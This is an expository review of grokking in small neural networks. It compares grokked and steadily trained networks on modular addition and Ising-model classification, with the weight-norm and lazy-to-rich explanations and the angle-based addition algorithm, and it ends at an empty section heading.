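# Do grokked and normally trained networks learn the same features and encode them equally efficiently?

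## What grokking is and which networks are being compared

Grokking is a pattern in the training of neural networks. A network that groks fits the examples it trains on early, does badly on new examples for a long time, and then becomes good at those too. Most networks improve on old and new examples at about the same time, and the name for that here is steady learning. Both routes can end in a network that does its task almost perfectly. This raises two questions about what is inside:

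1. Do the two networks compute the same things from their inputs?
2. If they do, does one of them store those computations more economically than the other?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which connect layers of simple units called neurons. Training changes the weights in small steps so that the network does better on the training data, a set of examples with known answers. An epoch is one pass through that set. Researchers hold back other examples, called test data, to check whether the network generalises, meaning that it also does well on examples it wasn't trained on.

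A network's performance can be measured by its accuracy, the share of examples it gets right, or by its loss. Loss is the finer measure, since two networks can both be 100% accurate while their losses differ a thousandfold. In the tasks that matter here, the network assigns a probability to every possible answer, and the usual loss is −ln p, averaged over examples, where p is the probability assigned to the right answer. A network that assigns equal probability to 97 answers has a loss of about 4.6, and one that assigns 99% to the right answer has a loss of about 0.01.

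A network with enough weights can also bring its training loss close to zero by memorising the training answers one at a time, which does not help with new examples. Weight decay, a common remedy, multiplies each weight by a number slightly below one at every training step. At settings common in work on grokking (a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay of 1), that number is 0.999, so a weight that the data do not sustain halves in about 700 steps.

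### The grokking curve

A team at OpenAI discovered grokking by accident while training a small network on arithmetic. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* (2024), a team member went on vacation and forgot to stop the run. Training normally stops once the test loss starts to climb, but this run continued far past that point, and the network became accurate on equations it had never seen. The team took the name from a novel by Robert Heinlein, in which to grok something is to understand it so completely that one merges with it.

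*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) reported the result. Its best-known example is division modulo 97. The numbers run from 0 to 96 and then wrap round, like hours on a clock, and x divided by y is the number that gives x when multiplied by y. For example, 1 divided by 2 is 49, since 2 × 49 = 98, which wraps round to 1. The network, a two-layer transformer, received each number as a bare symbol with no hint of its size or order, and it trained on half of the 9,312 possible equations. Its training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps, but its test accuracy barely rose until about step 100,000 and came near perfect only towards step 1,000,000. The stretch between near-perfect training accuracy and near-perfect test accuracy is the plateau. Test loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before falling, so during that time the network was putting less and less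 probability on the right answers to new questions.

That run used no weight decay, because Power and colleagues wanted to show how late generalisation can begin. On another task, they found that adding weight decay more than halved the data a network needed, compared with most of the other changes they tried. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained networks on addition modulo 113 and saw no grokking without weight decay or another form of regularisation. However, Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, prove for a very simple model that the delay can occur without weight decay, and that too much weight decay can keep the model from ever reaching a given test accuracy. So although weight decay often matters to grokking, the definition of grokking doesn't require it.

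Grokking is also not specific to one task or type of network. When Power and colleagues trained the same architecture on more of the equations from the same problem, the training and test curves tended to track each other closely, which is steady learning. With less data, the delay grew quickly. On one task, when the training set held between 25% and 30% of all equations, removing another 1% raised the median time to generalise by 40 to 50%. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, induced grokking on images, language and molecules, where it does not normally appear, and eliminated it on arithmetic.

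Since one setting shades into the other, someone has to draw a line. Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking vs. Learning*, the study at the centre of this comparison, do it with two times. Let t_train be the epoch at which a network comes within 5% of its best training accuracy, and t_test the epoch at which it comes within 5% of its best test accuracy. The grokking time is the gap between them:

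t_grok = t_test − t_train

A run groks if t_grok is greater than t_train, and otherwise it learns steadily. In the division example, the test time is about a thousand times the training time, but the rule is lenient enough to also count a network that fits its data at epoch 100 and generalises at epoch 201. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) is stricter, reserving the word for a large delay and warning against applying it to every late improvement in a validation curve. Both definitions depend on timing, not on the network's final test accuracy.

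Timing is also poor evidence of what has happened inside. Gning and Dohmatob separate three events that a training curve tends to blur: fitting the training data, learning a useful feature, and reaching high test accuracy. In their model each input contains one informative number and many numbers of pure noise. If θ is the strength with which the model uses the informative number, and ‖w‖ the overall size of its weights on the noise, then

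test accuracy = Φ(θ / ‖w‖)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Take a model that has learned the informative number fully, so that θ = 1. With ‖w‖ = 1 its test accuracy is still only 84%, and it passes 97% once ‖w‖ has fallen to 0.5. Someone watching the accuracy climb might well conclude that the model was learning its feature late, when it was in fact unlearning noise.

### Three comparisons

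Claims about what grokking does to a network rest on one of three comparisons, and readers can easily mistake a result from one for evidence about another.

Most of the literature compares a network that has grokked with the same network earlier in training, when it had only memorised its training data. Nanda and colleagues, for example, worked out the algorithm in the finished weights and then traced it back through training. They divided training into three phases: memorisation (to epoch 1,400), the formation of a mechanism that generalises (to 9,400) and the removal of the memorised material (to 14,000).

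Comparing a network before and after grokking is a good way to study how it changes, but it cannot settle whether grokked networks are special. If a network is more compact after grokking, the reason may be that delayed generalisation produces compact networks, or that any generalisation does, because a rule takes up less room than a list of answers. Both explanations predict the same before-and-after measurements, so telling them apart requires a network that learned the rule without the delay.

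*Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) compares grokked networks with separate networks that never generalise, rather than with an earlier stage of the same network. It uses effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions a weight matrix uses. In small networks that grokked, the effective rank of the first layer fell by 10.5%. In networks trained on random labels, where there is no rule to find, it fell by 1.1%. So fitting data is not enough to cause the larger drop, but these figures don't rule out the same drop in a steadily trained network.

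The relevant comparison for the two questions at the start is between a grokked network and a steadily trained one that are both good at the task and otherwise as similar as possible. Nanda and colleagues came close to it in passing. They report that their analysis broadly holds for networks trained on different fractions of the data, and that the gap between training and test loss disappears once there is enough data. But those networks differ in how much data they were trained on as well as in how training proceeded. Manning-Coe and colleagues hold the data, architecture and weight decay fixed and use a weight multiplier to change the size of the starting weights. They appear to be the only ones to have compared both features and encodings in this way.

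Much recent work makes a different comparison, between a slow grokking run and an accelerated one. In *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025) trained transformers for a million steps on addition modulo 117. Nearly all of them fitted the training data early, typically within the first thousand steps, and raising the learning rate relative to the size of the weights could induce grokking. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) ranks three methods of acceleration by the number of epochs each needs to reach the grokked state, and *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) cites a speed-up of more than fifty times for one technique. Epoch counts measure speed, not what a network has learned. Two runs that reach the same accuracy at epochs 200 and 10,000 may or may not have the same internal representations,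 and finding out requires examining the networks themselves.

### Features and encodings

Whether two networks are the same inside depends on both their features and their encodings. A feature is a property of the input that the network computes and uses. An encoding is how the network represents that feature in its weights and neurons.

One of the networks that Nanda and colleagues analyzed illustrates the difference between a feature and its encoding. It represents each number a from 0 to 112 using waves, one of which is cos(2π × 14a/113), which goes through 14 full cycles as a runs over its range. That wave, frequency 14, is a feature. The network uses five such frequencies, and 44 of its 512 neurons are devoted mainly to frequency 14. A second network that used the same five frequencies but had only four neurons for frequency 14 would have the same feature with a different encoding, which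 would be eleven times as efficient by a simple count of neurons.

Networks can differ in the form of their encodings as well as the size. *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (2026) compares how a grokked and a memorising network encode depth, the number of brackets still open in a string. A linear readout of the internal activity recovers depth better from the memorising network (R² of 0.95, where 1 is perfect) than from the grokked one (0.71). A small nonlinear readout recovers it almost perfectly from the grokked network (0.99), so the information is present, but a linear readout captures only part of it. A low linear score can therefore reflect how a network encodes a feature rather than whether it has learned the feature. Because the comparison is with a memorising network, it provides little evidence about networks that learn steadily.

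We have to compare the networks' internals even if they end with the same loss, because loss depends only on a network's outputs, and very different internals can produce the same outputs.

Modular addition is again the standard example for features. Researchers at MIT found that some networks add using a "clock" algorithm and others using a "pizza" algorithm. Both algorithms place the numbers on a circle but combine them differently. According to Quanta Magazine, the two are equally accurate in theory.

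Networks with the same loss can encode the same features with different numbers of neurons. A ReLU neuron, a common type, outputs its total input if that is positive and zero otherwise. If we replace one with ten copies and divide all the weights into and out of each copy by √10, each copy contributes a tenth of what the original did, so together they contribute the same amount on every input. Doing this to four neurons gives forty without changing the loss or the sum of the squared weights, which weight decay works to reduce. So neither the loss nor the usual penalty on large weights favors four neurons over forty.

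In practice, the losses are only roughly equal. In Manning-Coe and colleagues' modular addition runs, every network reaches 100% accuracy and the final losses are within 5% of each other. In their other task, classifying states of a simple magnet, the final accuracies are within 5% of each other, but the losses can differ by more than 50%.

### Why the answer matters

Small grokked networks have played an outsized role in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain what networks do from their internal workings. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), lists modular arithmetic in toy models among the work that followed the early studies of image networks. Modular arithmetic is one of the few cases in which researchers have read a complete algorithm out of the weights, and the networks they studied had grokked. If grokking produces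 unusual features, those findings describe a special case. Finding the same features in normally trained networks would remove that reason to doubt that the findings carry over to ordinary networks, but other reasons would remain, since modular addition is a very small part of what networks do.

The other reason is to find out whether the extra training that grokking requires improves the network. In the division example, more than 99% of the training came after the network had fitted the data. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) proposes that networks are more modular after grokking, which makes it easier to remove selected knowledge from them. Manning-Coe and colleagues, by contrast, conclude that if their results hold generally, grokking should be eliminated wherever possible.

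In both tasks studied, grokked and steadily trained networks learn the same features, but they can differ greatly in how efficiently they encode those features. The most compressible networks, measured by how many weights can be deleted before accuracy drops, come from steady training.

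## How to train a grokked and a steadily trained network that differ in little else

Manning-Coe and colleagues make their pairs of networks by multiplying all the small random starting weights by a factor w0, the weight multiplier. As w0 increases, training changes smoothly from steady learning to grokking.

Careless matching can create differences that aren't real. In early runs for *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, the delay between fitting the data and generalising appeared to be 2.18 times as long in transformers as in simpler networks. Most of that gap came from poorly chosen weight decay and learning rate for the transformers, and with better settings the ratio was 1.11.

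### The two set-ups

Manning-Coe and colleagues use two tasks. One is based on the Ising model, a simplified model of a magnet in which each "spin" on a grid points up or down. Below a critical temperature neighbouring spins tend to line up (the ordered phase), and above it they point more or less at random (the disordered phase). The network receives a snapshot of a 16 × 16 grid and has to classify it as ordered or disordered. It is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the grid to detect local patterns.

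The other task is to add two numbers, a and b, modulo 113. The input is a row of 226 entries, all zero except for two 1s, one in the first half that marks a and one in the second half that marks b.

| | Ising snapshots | Addition modulo 113 |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Two convolutional layers (2 and 4 channels), then a fully connected layer of 100 neurons | One hidden layer of 512 neurons |
| Adjustable parameters | 6,798 | 174,193 |
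| Training examples | 300 | 8,938 (70% of all pairs) |
| Test examples | 1,000 | 3,831 |
| Optimiser | Adam | Adam |
| Learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.005 |
| Weight decay | 0.1 | 0.00003 |
| Batch size | 300 | 64 |
| Epochs | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Seeds per multiplier | 5 or 10 | 10 or 5 |
| Grokking begins at | w0 ≈ 3 | w0 ≈ 0.4 |

Adam is a training rule that adjusts the step for each weight according to the recent size of that weight's gradient, which is the slope of the loss with respect to the weight. The batch size is the number of examples used to compute each step. A seed fixes the random starting weights, so runs with different seeds at the same multiplier repeat the same experiment from different starting weights. The paper's main text gives five seeds for the Ising task and ten for addition, but its appendix gives the reverse.

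The Ising runs take 100,000 steps and the addition runs take 140,000, although the Ising runs have a hundred times as many epochs. The epoch counts differ this much because of batch size. All 300 Ising snapshots go in one batch, so an epoch is a single step, whereas an epoch in the addition task is 140 steps.

Only the multiplier varies within a column. Because the columns differ from each other in nearly everything, a result that holds for addition but fails for the Ising task could have many causes besides the task itself.

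The last row of the table shows that the rescaled network is the grokked one in the Ising task but the steadily trained one in modular addition. A multiplier of 1 leaves the starting weights unchanged. In the Ising task, the unscaled network learns steadily, and Manning-Coe and colleagues have to enlarge its weights about threefold to make it grok. In modular addition, the unscaled network already groks, and they have to shrink its weights to less than half to make it learn steadily.

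At the end of training, the grokked and steadily trained addition networks match closely. The Ising networks match less closely, and their losses can differ by more than 50%. For most seeds, though, the two final losses are within a few percent of each other, so much of the difference is variation between seeds rather than a consistent gap. The variation grows somewhat at large multipliers, where one seed persistently fails to grok.

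### When a run counts as grokking

Under Manning-Coe and colleagues' rule, a run groks if t_grok = t_test − t_train is greater than t_train, so test accuracy must take more than twice as long as training accuracy to come within 5% of its best. Many runs are far from this threshold. In one run from *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, the network fitted its training data by step 1,000 and reached 99% accuracy on the test data at step 33,000. The gap is 32 times as long as the network took to fit the training data, so any sensible threshold would label the run as grokked.

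Whether a borderline run counts as grokking can depend on the threshold. Suppose a network's training accuracy comes within 5% of its best at epoch 60, and its test accuracy does so at epoch 130. With a 5% threshold, t_grok is 130 − 60 = 70, which is more than 60, so the run counts as grokking. Suppose the same run's training and test accuracy come within 1% of their best at epochs 100 and 180. With a 1% threshold, t_grok is 180 − 100 = 80, which is less than 100, so the run counts as steady learning.

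Whether a network counts as grokked also depends on how fast it fits its training data. Manning-Coe and colleagues find that in both tasks, networks fit their training data sooner as the multiplier rises. Suppose two networks both generalise at epoch 110, but one fits its training data at epoch 60 and the other, with larger starting weights, at epoch 40. The gaps are 50 and 70 epochs, so only the second counts as grokked, although both generalise at the same time. This can only affect runs close to the onset of grokking, but it's a reason to treat 3 and 0.4 as rough markers.

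The Ising task needs a threshold relative to the best accuracy. About 10% of its training snapshots come from temperatures so close to the critical one that a snapshot's phase can't be determined from any of its physical properties. A network can reach 100% on the training data only by memorising the answers for these 30 or so, and the best it can do on new snapshots is about 95%. Under a fixed threshold of 99%, as in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, no Ising network would count as having generalised. The relative rule puts t_test at the point where test accuracy reaches about 90%. But the rule sets no minimum accuracy, so a network whose test accuracy rose early to 60% and stayed there would count as a steady learner.

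t_grok also doesn't distinguish a long plateau followed by a sudden rise from a slow climb that starts early. *Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026) separates these cases by recording both the onset, when test accuracy passes 5% of its eventual maximum, and the offset, when it passes 95%.

Finally, the label "grokked" or "steadily trained" applies to a single run, because runs that differ only in their seed can vary so much that an average describes none of them well. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* includes five such runs. Four had delays of 20,000, 26,000, 32,000 and 210,000 steps, and the fifth had not generalised when training stopped at step 400,000.

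### Why change the starting weights

Training on less data also induces grokking, as Power and colleagues found, and so does weakening the weight decay, up to a point. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* reports that grokking occurs only within a narrow range of weight decay, and that networks outside it don't generalise. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) reports grokking with weight decay replaced by a penalty on either the sum of the absolute weights or the sum of a weight matrix's singular values (the amounts by which it stretches its inputs in different directions). Weakening either penalty lengthens the delay before the network generalises.

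These methods are poorly suited to comparing encodings because they act on the network throughout training. A penalty on the weights' absolute values pushes many weights towards zero, and a penalty on singular values pushes weight matrices towards low rank. If two networks trained under different penalties differed in how many weights can be deleted, the penalty would be the obvious explanation, regardless of how long generalisation was delayed. Training on different amounts of data causes a similar problem, since the network with more data must fit more examples.

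The multiplier acts only once, before the first step. After that, both networks train on the same data with the same penalty, so any difference between them must come from their starting weights. Those weights may have a lasting effect, but Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, suggest that the effect can fade. They measured the weight norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights, when a network generalised on modular addition. It varied by only 1 to 2% across training sets of different sizes, and barely moved when they changed the learning rate tenfold. When they rescaled the weights once, after the network had memorised its data, training brought the norm back and the time of grokking changed by no more than about 15%. But they used a weight decay of about 1 in most runs. Manning-Coe and colleagues' addition networks have a decay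 of 0.00003, so their starting weights may well have a more lasting effect.

### Why larger starting weights delay generalisation

The method comes from *Omnigrok*, in which Liu and colleagues explain the delay by the weight norm. For each norm, they look for the lowest training loss a network can reach. Plotted against the norm, training loss has the shape of an L: it is high when the weights are too small to fit the data and close to zero everywhere above that. Test loss has the shape of a U, with its lowest point at some intermediate norm, W_c. A network that starts far above W_c soon finds weights that fit the training data, and from then on the training loss gives it almost no reason to change. Only weight decay continues to act. If decay shrinks the norm by a fraction γ at each step, the time it takes to get from the starting norm W_start down to W_c is

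t ≈ ln(W_start / W_c) / γ

With weight decay γ = 0.001, a network whose weight norm starts at four times W_c takes about 1,400 steps to shrink to W_c. Doubling the starting norm adds about 700 steps, while cutting the weight decay to a tenth makes the delay ten times as long.

Liu and colleagues tested this on a small network trained to imitate another small network. When its starting weights were half the usual size, it generalised quickly whatever the weight decay. When they were twice the usual size, it never generalised without weight decay, generalised slowly with a little, and generalised faster with a lot. The time to fit the training data did not depend on weight decay, but the time to generalise was inversely proportional to it, as the formula predicts.

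More recent work refines the formula. In Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, the delay is proportional to

ln(V_mem / V_post) / (ηλ)

where V_mem is the squared norm once the network has memorised its data, V_post the squared norm after it generalises, η the learning rate and λ the weight decay. They derive upper and lower bounds of this form and check them in 293 runs. The ratio of squared norms ranged from 7.5 to 28.5 in their experiments, so a nearly fourfold increase in the ratio lengthens the predicted delay by only about two thirds. *Tracing the Path to Grokking* (2025), on the other hand, has the delay growing almost linearly with the multiplier. The two results need not conflict, since memorising the data changes the norm and V_mem is therefore not the norm the network started with.

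The formula cannot fully explain grokking, because networks can grok while their weights grow. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) shows this for modular arithmetic without weight decay. They think the large starting norm matters because it changes how the network learns early in training.

A toy example helps to explain their idea. Take a network with two weights, u and v, whose output is u × v × x, and suppose that fitting the data requires u × v to rise by 1. If both weights start at 10, the product has to go from 100 to 101, and each weight needs to grow by only 0.5%. If both start at 0.5, the product has to go from 0.25 to 1.25, and each weight has to more than double. A network with large weights can therefore fit its training data while hardly changing any of them. Its neurons go on responding to nearly the same random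 mixtures of inputs as before training, and what it learns is a new way to combine those. Researchers call this lazy training, and they call it rich training when the network changes its features to suit the task. In the lazy case the output is close to a straight-line approximation around the starting weights w_s:

f(w, x) ≈ f(w_s, x) + ∇f(w_s, x) · (w − w_s)

The gradient ∇f stays fixed at its starting value, and it plays the part of the features.

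On this account, a network groks when it first fits the training data lazily, with features that don't generalise, and only later learns better ones. Kumar and colleagues say this requires starting features that suit the task badly, training that starts out lazy, and enough data for the network to generalise eventually, but not so much that test loss simply follows training loss. Their main example is learning a quadratic function of D inputs. A lazy network needs a number of examples proportional to D² to generalise, while one that learns features can do so with a number proportional to D. With a training set between those sizes, the network can fit the data at once but has to learn features before it can generalise.

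Large starting weights can make training lazy, and so can multiplying the network's output by a constant α, the readout scale. Kumar and colleagues found that changing α alone could make grokking gradually disappear in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) formally describes the same two stages, in which the network quickly approaches the lazy solution and then slowly drifts to the rich one. Chou and colleagues object to a strict version of this account because they find that features improve before test accuracy does.

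Lyle and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it was still unclear whether the weight norm is a cause of grokking or a side effect. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* has since tested this directly by resetting the norm to a chosen value after every training step. The networks grokked at every norm tried, but raising the norm from 85% to 115% of its usual value at grokking made them take about 19 times as long to grok. The effect changed when the network included layer normalisation, which rescales the activity inside the network and so separates the size of the weights from the size of the output. The norm therefore matters where it sets the scale of the network's function, which is broadly what one would expect from the lazy-to-rich account.

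Delays with different causes may not be alike. Gning and Dohmatob show that, in their simple model, starting weights, weight decay, sample size and signal strength can produce similar learning curves through different mechanisms. So Manning-Coe and colleagues' findings on grokking caused by large starting weights may not hold for grokking caused by scarce data.

### What else the multiplier changes

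*Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (Singh, Misra and Orvieto, 2026) shows that using the readout scale α to control laziness can bring other changes with it. These come from how researchers correct for step size. With squared-error loss and plain gradient descent, multiplying the output by α makes the gradient about α² times as large, because the output becomes α times as sensitive to the weights and the error also grows with the output. To keep the steps the same size, Kumar and colleagues divide the learning rate by α².

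Singh and colleagues trained transformers on addition modulo 113 with cross-entropy loss and AdamW, a variant of Adam. Dividing the learning rate by α² is the wrong correction in this setup. The error under cross-entropy is a difference between probabilities, so it cannot grow in proportion to α, and AdamW cancels the remaining factor of α by dividing the gradient by its own recent size. The steps are therefore already about equal, and the correction makes them unequal by shrinking them to a quarter of their size at α = 2. It also cuts weight decay to a quarter, because standard software multiplies weight decay by the learning rate.

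With the correction, a larger α slowed generalisation, as the lazy-to-rich account predicts, but with a fixed learning rate it sped generalisation up. Singh and colleagues conclude that with a fixed learning rate, α works like an inverse temperature, which controls how sharply the network's probabilities favour its top answer. They studied only transformers on modular addition with adaptive optimisers, so their result limits the lazy-to-rich account but does not refute it in other settings.

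Manning-Coe and colleagues avoid this confound by keeping the learning rate and weight decay fixed at every multiplier. But a higher multiplier also makes the weights change more slowly in relative terms under Adam, because the size of Adam's steps depends little on the size of the weights. A step of 0.001 is 1% of a weight of 0.1 but only about 0.33% of a weight of 0.3. In a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and no constant terms, multiplying all the weights by w0 also multiplies the output by w0², so a multiplier of 0.4 cuts the output to 16% of its original size and a multiplier of 2 quadruples it. A high w0 therefore combines larger weights, slower relative change and more extreme starting probabilities. The pairs are well suited to testing whether grokking and steady training lead to the same result, but less useful for finding which of these changes is responsible if the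 results differ.

### Could the scaling damage the network?

The most serious worry about the design is that large starting weights may harm the network as well as delay generalisation. If so, comparing grokked and steadily trained networks would really mean comparing damaged networks with healthy ones. *Position* (2025) describes grokking as a special case of a poorly initialised set-up. Liu and colleagues remarked that inducing grokking on ordinary tasks with large weights "seems a bit artificial".

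Chou and colleagues argue for damage using one of Liu and colleagues' own examples, MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Liu and colleagues had produced grokking on it by enlarging the starting weights and using only 1,000 of the 60,000 training images. In Chou and colleagues' version, with weights at six times their normal size, the network did generalise late, but its final test accuracy was only about 80%. They note that a support vector machine easily gets close to 98% on MNIST. That comparison is fair only if the support vector machine is also trained on just 1,000 images, but 80% is a poor result in any case.

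They split the network into two parts to see what was going wrong: an encoder (everything up to the last layer) and a readout, which turns the encoder's output into an answer. At intervals during training, they froze the encoder and trained a new readout on it with strong weight decay. The accuracy of this new readout, called a linear probe, shows how good the encoder's features are, even when the network's own readout uses them badly.

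The probe's accuracy fell during the plateau, when it should have risen if the network had been slowly learning better features. By a separate measure, the ten digits also became more entangled in the encoder's output. The gap between training and test accuracy was much larger for the network than for the probe, which suggests that the network's own readout was overfitting. Chou and colleagues conclude that the late rise in accuracy came from a badly adjusted readout on top of deteriorating features, and they class the example as spurious grokking.

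Under standard training, both the delay and the warning signs disappeared. However, this control lowered the multiplier on the starting weights from 6 to 1 and also raised the number of training images from 1,000 to 10,000. Liu and colleagues had found that more data can reduce or remove grokking on MNIST even when the starting weights are large. The control therefore shows that the recipe as a whole caused the delay and the warning signs, but not how much the large starting weights contributed.

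Like the MNIST example, the Ising pair uses small images and a tiny training set, and grokking requires weights well above their normal size. But Manning-Coe and colleagues' comparison is better controlled, because the steadily trained network is trained on the same 300 snapshots. It also shows no loss of accuracy as large as the one on MNIST. The final accuracies are within 5% of each other, and the physics limits any network to about 95%. Milder damage remains possible, since one seed never groks and three of the grokked networks have noisier features. Running a linear probe at intervals through the plateau would help settle the question.

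Damage is much less of a worry for modular addition, because the network groks with its starting weights unscaled and ends at 100% accuracy. Chou and colleagues treat modular addition as genuine grokking, with features that improve gradually. However, their grokking and non-grokking networks for this task are less closely matched than Manning-Coe and colleagues' networks. In the simpler of Chou and colleagues' two architectures, the grokking network trained on 50% of the input pairs and the other on 60%, and the learning rates differed twentyfold.

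In this task, the steadily trained network is the one with altered starting weights. Making those weights small removes the delay in generalisation, but it could also separately lead to a more compact encoding. If the steadily trained network turns out to be easier to compress, the reason may be that it started small, not that it generalised on time. Separating these explanations would require comparing networks with the same weight multiplier but different delays.

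## Features learned for modular addition

Networks that generalise on addition modulo 113 usually turn each number into an angle and add the angles. Nanda and colleagues discovered this by reverse-engineering a small transformer, and other researchers have since found much the same solution in simpler networks. For this task, the question is whether grokked and steadily trained networks both add angles, and how we could test that.

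### Adding with angles

The numbers from 0 to P − 1 can be spaced evenly around a circle, with a at the angle 2πa/P. Adding the angles of a and b gives the angle of a + b modulo P, because angles repeat after a full turn. The numbers can also go around the circle k times, which puts a at the angle ωa, where ω = 2πk/P and k is the frequency. With P = 113 there are 56 different frequencies, since k and 113 − k have the same cosine.

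A network cannot store an angle as such, but it can store the angle's sine and cosine. The algorithm then has three steps:

1. Convert a and b into cos(ωa), sin(ωa), cos(ωb) and sin(ωb).
2. Multiply these and combine the products to get the sine and cosine of the sum:
 cos(ω(a + b)) = cos(ωa)cos(ωb) − sin(ωa)sin(ωb)
 sin(ω(a + b)) = sin(ωa)cos(ωb) + cos(ωa)sin(ωb)
3. For every possible answer c, compute
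 cos(ω(a + b − c)) = cos(ω(a + b))cos(ωc) + sin(ω(a + b))sin(ωc)

The last step needs only a weighted sum, because cos(ωc) and sin(ωc) are fixed numbers that the output weights can store. This sum reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

Take 3 + 6 modulo 7, which is 2. At frequency 1 each number is 51.4° further round than the last, so 3 sits at 154.3° and 6 at 308.6°. Their cosines are −0.901 and 0.623, and their sines are 0.434 and −0.782. Step 2 gives

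cos = (−0.901)(0.623) − (0.434)(−0.782) = −0.22
sin = (0.434)(0.623) + (−0.901)(−0.782) = 0.97

which is the point at 102.9°, where 2 sits. Here is the output of step 3 for each candidate answer, at all three frequencies that exist modulo 7:

| Candidate c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
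| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

Every frequency gives its highest output for the right answer, 2, but the next highest outputs are for 1 and 3 at frequency 1, 5 and 6 at frequency 2, and 0 and 4 at frequency 3. Adding the frequencies therefore raises the output for the right answer and evens out the outputs for the wrong ones. The margin, the gap between the output for the right answer and the highest output for a wrong one, is 0.38 with frequency 1 alone and 3.5 with all three.

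Modulo 113, a single frequency does much worse. The closest wrong answer scores 0.9985, only 0.0015 below the correct one, and because 113 is prime, the margin is the same for every frequency. A network could compensate by scaling up its outputs enormously, but that takes large weights, which weight decay penalizes. The transformer studied by Nanda and colleagues avoids the problem by using five frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. An answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.990 at frequency 35, so the two nearly cancel. An answer wrong by 16 scores high at both (0.994 and 0.961), but frequency 52 gives it −0.56.

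How many frequencies does a network need? McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, prove that the number grows only with the logarithm of P. Their result assumes that each neuron carries a single frequency and that the frequencies are random. If m frequencies each contribute a wave of height 1, the margin exceeds δm with probability at least ρ as long as

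m > (2 ln P − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For P = 113, δ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the right-hand side is 5.2, so six random frequencies are enough for a 90% chance of a margin above 0.6, about 400 times the margin of a single frequency.

### How neurons multiply

Step 2 requires products, but an ordinary layer of neurons cannot multiply two inputs, because each neuron only applies a fixed function to a weighted sum. A transformer's attention layers do multiply signals together, but Manning-Coe and colleagues' addition network has only one hidden layer of ordinary neurons.

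Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, solved this case by writing down weights that do the task. The network squares each neuron's total input. A neuron with frequency k gives the number a the weight cos(ωa + φ₁) and the number b the weight cos(ωb + φ₂), where the phases φ₁ and φ₂ shift the two waves sideways. Squaring the sum of the two gives

1 + ½cos(2ωa + 2φ₁) + ½cos(2ωb + 2φ₂) + cos(ω(a + b) + φ₁ + φ₂) + cos(ω(a − b) + φ₁ − φ₂)

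The fourth term is the useful one, since it depends on a + b. The neuron then passes its output to each candidate answer c through the weight cos(ωc + φ₃). Multiplying the useful term by this weight produces, among other things,

½cos(ω(a + b − c) + φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃)

If φ₃ = φ₁ + φ₂, the phases drop out, leaving the wave from step 3. This term is the same for every neuron, so at the right answer N neurons contribute a total of N/2. The unwanted terms keep their phases. If these phases vary at random from neuron to neuron, the terms mostly cancel, and their sum grows only with the square root of N. With 100 neurons, the useful terms add up to 50, while each kind of unwanted term typically adds up to less than 10.

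Trained networks end up close to this design. Gromov found that φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃ clustered around zero in weights trained with plain gradient descent, and more tightly in those trained with AdamW. The trained networks also reached full accuracy with fewer neurons than the formula needs, because training can adjust the phases so that the unwanted terms cancel better than they would by chance.

In Gromov's account, a wider network has more versions of each feature rather than new features. Some of this repetition is useful, which matters when judging how efficiently a network encodes its features. Exact copies of a neuron add nothing, but neurons with the same frequency and different phases help cancel the unwanted terms.

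Manning-Coe and colleagues use ReLU neurons instead of squaring. Gromov tried the same weights with ReLU and found that they still work but need a wider network to reach 100% accuracy. There is no proof for the ReLU case.

The number of frequencies a network uses depends heavily on its architecture. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) restates a theorem by Morwani and colleagues about squaring networks with at least 4(P − 1) neurons, which is 448 for P = 113. Networks of this kind that achieve the largest possible margin for their weight size have one frequency per neuron and use every frequency at least once. McCracken and colleagues report that networks with one hidden layer tend to use all the frequencies when they receive the inputs directly as rows of zeros and ones. Networks with more layers, or with an embedding (a trainable table that first converts each number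 into a list of features), use far fewer.

The figures in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* fit this pattern. There are 48 frequencies modulo 97. About 45 of them carried 99% of the first layer's Fourier content in one-hidden-layer networks, while about four carried 90% of the embedding's Fourier content in transformers. Manning-Coe and colleagues' network has one hidden layer, 512 neurons and bare inputs, so most of the 56 frequencies are probably present whether or not it grokked.

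### Measuring how periodic a neuron is

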